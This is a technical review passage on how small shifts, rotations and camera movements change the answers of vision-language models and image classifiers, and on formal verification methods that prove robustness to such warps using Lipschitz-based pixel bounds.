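Some newer models combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about a picture. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions about 14,000 pictures and counted how often a small change to the picture changed the answer. The third column of the table shows the average case, and the last column shows the worst case over the few versions tried.

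| Change | Versions per picture | Answers changed | Pictures with any change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift of up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Resizing to 90% and back | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures. If all pictures were equally sensitive and the shifts acted independently, that figure would be about 40%. The failures therefore cluster on certain pictures, as they did for Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers. The control in the last row, resizing a picture and restoring it, changed more answers than a typical shift, even though it moves nothing and only blurs the picture slightly. Some of the effect of rotation may also come from resampling.

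Shifting or rotating a picture can correct a wrong answer as well as make a right one wrong. In one run, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Rotations turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. An attacker would use only the changes that make a right answer wrong, which were 4% of the shifted versions of correctly answered pictures and 9% of the rotated ones. Rotation can also change the correct answer to a question about what is left of or above something, and such cases are not adversarial examples.

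Larger models were no steadier. Across all the image changes, including misleading text written on the picture, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 38% to 48% between the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, and from 47% to 67% between the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. Larger models generally coped better with rotation in COVAR, which seems to conflict with this result, but the misleading text caused many of the changed answers here. A model can also change few answers because it barely uses the picture. The steadiest model, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, changed its answer on 20% of pictures but answered only 33% of the questions correctly.

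Wani and colleagues also attacked pixel values with PGD at a limit of 8/255 and succeeded more than 79% of the time, compared with the 17% of pictures on which either rotation changed the answer. The comparison is uneven because PGD follows the gradient for many steps, while the rotation test tried only two fixed angles.

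## Proving that a range of camera movements is harmless

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Ruoss and colleagues point out that many networks withstood strong attacks but were later fooled by more sophisticated ones. Even a grid search leaves the warps between its grid points untested. Formal verification covers those too, because it aims to prove that no warp in a given range changes the label.

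A verifier is a program that subtracts a wrong label's score from the correct label's score and computes the lowest value this gap can take over all the images the warps can produce. If the gap stays above zero for every wrong label, the classifier is safe for that picture and that range. The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, so many verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that a negative bound leaves the case undecided, because the true minimum may still be positive.

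A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these programs, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong result incurs a 150-point penalty (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Batten and colleagues verified networks against rotation, scaling, shear and shifts. In 2026, Durand and colleagues extended the method to the homographies that a moving camera causes.

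### From a turning camera to a matrix

A camera photographs a flat surface, such as a road sign, and then turns and moves. Let $X$ be a point on the surface in the first camera's coordinates. In the second camera's coordinates the same point is $RX + t$, where the matrix $R$ describes the turn and the vector $t$ the move. Adding $t$ is not a matrix multiplication, but for a flat surface one can rewrite it as one. Every point of a plane satisfies $n^\top X = -d$ for a fixed vector $n$ and number $d$, so $t = -\tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top X$. A further matrix $K$, built from the focal length $f$ and the image centre, converts directions in space into pixel positions. Together they give the homography

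$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)K^{-1}$$

Durand and colleagues use yaw, a turn to the left or right, as their main example. The camera stays in place, so $t = 0$ and the formula no longer depends on the plane. The result then holds for any scene, flat or not, which agrees with the rule in MIT's chapter that a pure camera rotation always produces a homography.

To fill in the new image, the program needs the position in the old image from which each pixel takes its colour. A pixel $a$ columns to the right of the centre and $b$ rows below it records light from the direction $(a, b, f)$. Turning this direction by the yaw angle $\psi$ gives

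$$(a\cos\psi + f\sin\psi,\;\; b,\;\; f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi)$$

Rescaling it so that the third number is $f$ again gives the source position:

$$a_0 = \frac{a + f\tan\psi}{1 - \frac{a}{f}\tan\psi}, \qquad b_0 = \frac{b/\cos\psi}{1 - \frac{a}{f}\tan\psi}$$

This is a perspective warp in which a single angle sets all eight coefficients.

### One pixel as the angle changes

In this example, the image is 32×32, the focal length is 48 pixels, and we follow the pixel in column 20, which is 4.5 columns to the right of the centre. The picture around it has an even brightness of 0.8, except for a dark vertical line in column 23 with a brightness of 0.2.

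| Yaw | Source column | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.25° | 21.06 | 0.80 |
| 2.5° | 22.12 | 0.73 |
| 3.52° | 23.00 | 0.20 |
| 3.75° | 23.19 | 0.32 |
| 5° | 24.27 | 0.80 |

Verifiers work with straight lines, so the program must find lines that provably stay below and above this curve. It starts with a lower line that fits the curve as closely as possible at a few sampled angles without rising above it at any of them. With samples at 0°, 2.5° and 5°, one such line is flat at 0.726. This line is above the curve at some angles between the samples, since the curve falls to 0.20 at 3.52°.

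Lipschitz optimisation repairs the line. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its slope never exceeds some fixed number $L$. Here the source moves by at most 0.87 columns per degree and the brightness changes by at most 0.6 per column, so $L = 0.52$ per degree. (For a sloping line, one adds the line's own slope.) Let $J$ be the amount by which the line lies above the curve. Between two angles $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, $J$ can't exceed

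$$\frac{J(\psi_1) + J(\psi_2)}{2} + \frac{L}{2}\,(\psi_2 - \psi_1)$$

which is the height at which the steepest possible climbs from the two ends would meet.

The formula gives a limit of 0.61 for each half of the range, from 0° to 2.5° and from 2.5° to 5°. The program then splits both halves and finds an actual error of 0.41 at 3.75°. The error between 0° and 2.5° can now be at most 0.29, so the program drops that half. The highest remaining limit is 0.53, for the angles from 2.5° to 3.75°. Lowering the line by 0.53 puts it at 0.196, just below the true minimum, and makes it valid at every angle in the range. Durand and colleagues continue splitting until the limit is within 0.01 of the largest error found, with a cap on the number of steps.

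A single line fits such a dip badly. Even the best sloping line that never rises above the curve averages only 0.37 over the range. A piecewise-linear lower bound uses two lines that meet at the bottom of the dip and takes the higher one at each angle, which raises the average to 0.50. A piecewise-linear upper bound takes the lowest of its lines at each angle.

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ being large enough. Durand and colleagues report correcting errors in the earlier method's code, including a term missing from $L$. If $L$ is too small, the program can stop early and accept a line that crosses the curve, which invalidates any proof built on that line.

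### From pixel bounds to a label

The program repeats this for every pixel and passes the bounds to a verifier called VENUS. All the bounds depend on the same yaw angle, which makes them much more useful than a separate range for each pixel. Suppose one pixel has the value $0.5 + 0.1\psi$ and another has $0.5 - 0.1\psi$, where the yaw angle $\psi$ is between 0° and 5°, and the network's score gap is their sum minus 0.8. With separate ranges, the lowest pixel values are 0.5 and 0, so the gap could be −0.3 and the proof fails. With the shared angle, the sum is always 1 and the gap is always 0.2.

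The networks consist of weighted sums and units that output the larger of their input and zero. VENUS represents each unit by an on-off switch and searches the combinations of switches, discarding whole groups that can't produce a wrong label. A network with two layers of 256 units has 512 switches.

This search is complete, so with enough time it gives a definite answer for the set of images within the bounds. That set also contains images that no yaw produces, since each pixel may take any value between its bounds. An image without a proof may therefore still be safe, and the share of verified images is a lower limit on the share that survives every attack in the range.

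### When the denominator reaches zero

The denominator is always 1 for an affine warp, but for a yaw it is zero when $\tan\psi = f/a$. At that angle, the light reaching the pixel travels parallel to the first camera's image plane, so the first camera can't have recorded it. The source position goes to infinity and its slope grows without limit near that angle, so it has no Lipschitz constant on any range that contains the angle.

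The critical angle differs from pixel to pixel. Durand and colleagues found it between 72° and 90° in their tests, far above the yaw angles of at most 20° that they checked. They exclude it and then derive where the slope can be largest. For the horizontal source position, they check both ends of the range and one angle in between. (The slope is in fact smallest at the angle in between, so checking it is harmless.)

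Forward movement over a ground plane has the same problem, because the denominator reaches zero when the ground point shown by a pixel is exactly as far forward as the camera's other position. Roll, a turn about the viewing direction, is an ordinary image rotation and has no critical angle.

### Speed and tightness compared with the affine method

Batten and colleagues' program can't handle perspective, so Durand and colleagues compared the two methods on plain image rotations. The last column gives the reduction in the area between the lower and upper bounds.

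| Rotation | Dataset | Batten and colleagues | Durand and colleagues | Time saved | Area saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | MNIST | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 92% | 0.6% |
| 5° | CIFAR-10 | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 89% | 1.0% |
| 20° | MNIST | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 60% | 5.6% |
| 20° | CIFAR-10 | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 40% | 7.3% |

The published headline figures, an 89% speedup and 7% tighter bounds, come from different ranges. The method is fastest on small rotations, where the bounds hardly improve. Most of the time saved comes from halving the range at the start, which reduces later splitting, and from processing the pixels in parallel.

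Tighter bounds can greatly increase the share of images verified. When Batten and colleagues replaced single lines with piecewise-linear bounds, that share rose from 20% to 48% for a convolutional network on MNIST under a 10° rotation. For a two-layer network under a 5° rotation, it rose only from 26% to 28%, partly because looseness in the bounds grows from layer to layer. Durand and colleagues don't report how many more images can be verified with their further 7% improvement.

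Dividing the range into smaller pieces and verifying each one separately can help even more. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) verified 86% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30° either way with 6° intervals, and 98% with 1° intervals. The network classified only 98% correctly without rotation, so 98% was the maximum. Batten and colleagues' tighter bounds had reached 91% with 6° intervals.

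Cohen and colleagues' program, Super-DeepG, is fast enough to make small intervals practical. The best line below a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so the program uses a direct formula to try a line through each sample, instead of a general solver. The formula runs on a graphics card for all pixels at once. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image for a proof that took an older program, DeepG, 211 seconds. On TinyImageNet, it verified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5° either way, although the network had no geometric training. The program covers only affine warps.

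### Camera movements on competition networks

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP against six camera movements, one at a time, using 100 images from each dataset. Here are the percentages of images VENUS verified.

| Movement | Range | Effect on the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | rotation | 61 | 69 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0° to 5° | vertical shift and tilt | 5 | 10 |
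| Yaw | 0° to 5° | sideways shift and tilt | 25 | 7 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | zoom with perspective | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | shear | 73 | 83 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | vertical scaling | 53 | 24 |

For a network trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, VENUS verified no image under any movement. It ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases, so some of those images may be safe. Replacing the black borders with a reflection of the picture didn't change the GTSRB results.

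The share of images verified falls quickly as the range grows. On MNIST, VENUS verified 76% of images for yaw angles up to 1°, 57% up to 3°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°. Some of this drop comes from the method, because the pixel curves bend more over a wide range and straight lines fit them less well. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest it could raise these figures considerably.

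Durand and colleagues suggest that networks cope better with roll and sideways movement because these cause affine warps, which are common in training and closer to pixel perturbations. Vertical movement doesn't fit this explanation, because it also causes an affine warp but its results are close to those for forward movement, which doesn't cause one.

The size of the displacement may explain more of the low figures for yaw and pitch. If the smallest critical angle, 72°, belongs to pixels at the edge of the image, the focal length is about 1.5 times the image width. A 5° yaw then shifts an MNIST digit by about 3.7 pixels, while a 5° roll moves the corners by 1.7 pixels and leaves the centre in place. The perspective part of the yaw adds only about half a pixel along each axis at the edges. The low figures therefore mostly reflect shifts. They are relevant to a real camera, which can't turn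 without shifting the picture, but are weak evidence that perspective distortion itself does much harm.

The ranges in metres are harder to interpret. A sideways move slants the picture by the distance moved divided by the camera's height above the ground plane, so moving one metre changes the picture a lot near the ground but very little from an aircraft.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They took the pictures from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and reduced them to 32×32 pixels to make verification feasible. The network classified 594 test images correctly and 62 incorrectly. They drew the cases to verify from the correctly classified images, and VENUS verified 16% of these cases for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

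Training had included random rotations, shifts and perspective warps, but no method that targeted worst cases. Durand and colleagues interpreted the result as a practical vulnerability to camera motion.

The 10 cm result in particular should be treated with caution. For a camera 100 m above the ground, a sideways move of 10 cm shifts no pixel of a 32-pixel image by more than 0.016 pixels, and even at 10 m the limit is 0.16 pixels. It would be surprising if such a small shift changed the label of most pictures. Loose bounds, timeouts or a much lower assumed camera height could also explain the figure, and showing that the network fails would require counterexamples.

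### Where the method stops

Unless the camera only rotates, the proofs need a flat scene in which no object hides another, and the position of the plane must be known. All the proofs need a known focal length and corrected lens distortion. For scenes with depth, *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images that a 3D model made of many soft coloured blobs can produce when the camera's position and direction are uncertain. This method requires building such a model of the scene first.

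Network and image size also limit verification. Computing the pixel bounds took 44 times as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and VENUS took about 650 times as long for the traffic-sign network as for the MNIST one. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 50 of 100 images under yaw. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. GeoRobust, by Wang and colleagues, handles ImageNet classifiers, but its lower bound on the worst case is an estimate.

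The tests also vary one movement at a time, although the formula allows all six at once. Each extra movement would multiply the number of pieces to prove, just as it multiplies the points of a grid search.

### Few parameters against many

Because camera movements have few parameters, a program can prove them harmless by trying every case, even without looking inside the network. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) considered rotations that round every source position to the nearest pixel, so tiny changes of angle often produce the same picture. For a 299×299 image and rotations of up to 2° either way, at most 95,496 different pictures exist, and a program can try them all. The number depends on the image size and the range of angles, not on the network. Across twelve kinds of image change and fifteen vision systems, some of them commercial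 services, Pei and colleagues could verify 31.7% of the test images on average. Bilinear blending rules out this method because it makes pixel values change gradually with the angle, so verifiers for blended images need bounds like those above.

Such a count is infeasible when each pixel moves separately, but bounding the pixel values is still easy. Ruoss and colleagues compute the exact range of values that each pixel can reach within a given displacement. In a greyscale image with no smoothness limit, every combination of values within these ranges is possible, so the bounds contain no impossible images. Verification is difficult because the set of possible images is so large. No shared angle links the pixels, so the verifier has to allow for the worst combination of their values.

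On a small MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Ruoss and colleagues verified 91% of images when each pixel could move by up to 0.3 pixels along each axis, 50% at 0.5 pixels and 5% at 0.9. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues used a different network and verified 98% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°, which move the corners by about 10 pixels.

Limiting the difference between neighbouring displacements restores some of the dependence between pixels. For displacements of up to 0.5 pixels, a limit of 0.1 raised the share of images verified from 50% to 69%, and a limit of 0.01 raised it to 91%. With the tighter limit, displacements at opposite ends of a row in a 28-pixel-wide image can differ by at most 0.27 pixels, so the flow is close to a shift of the whole picture.
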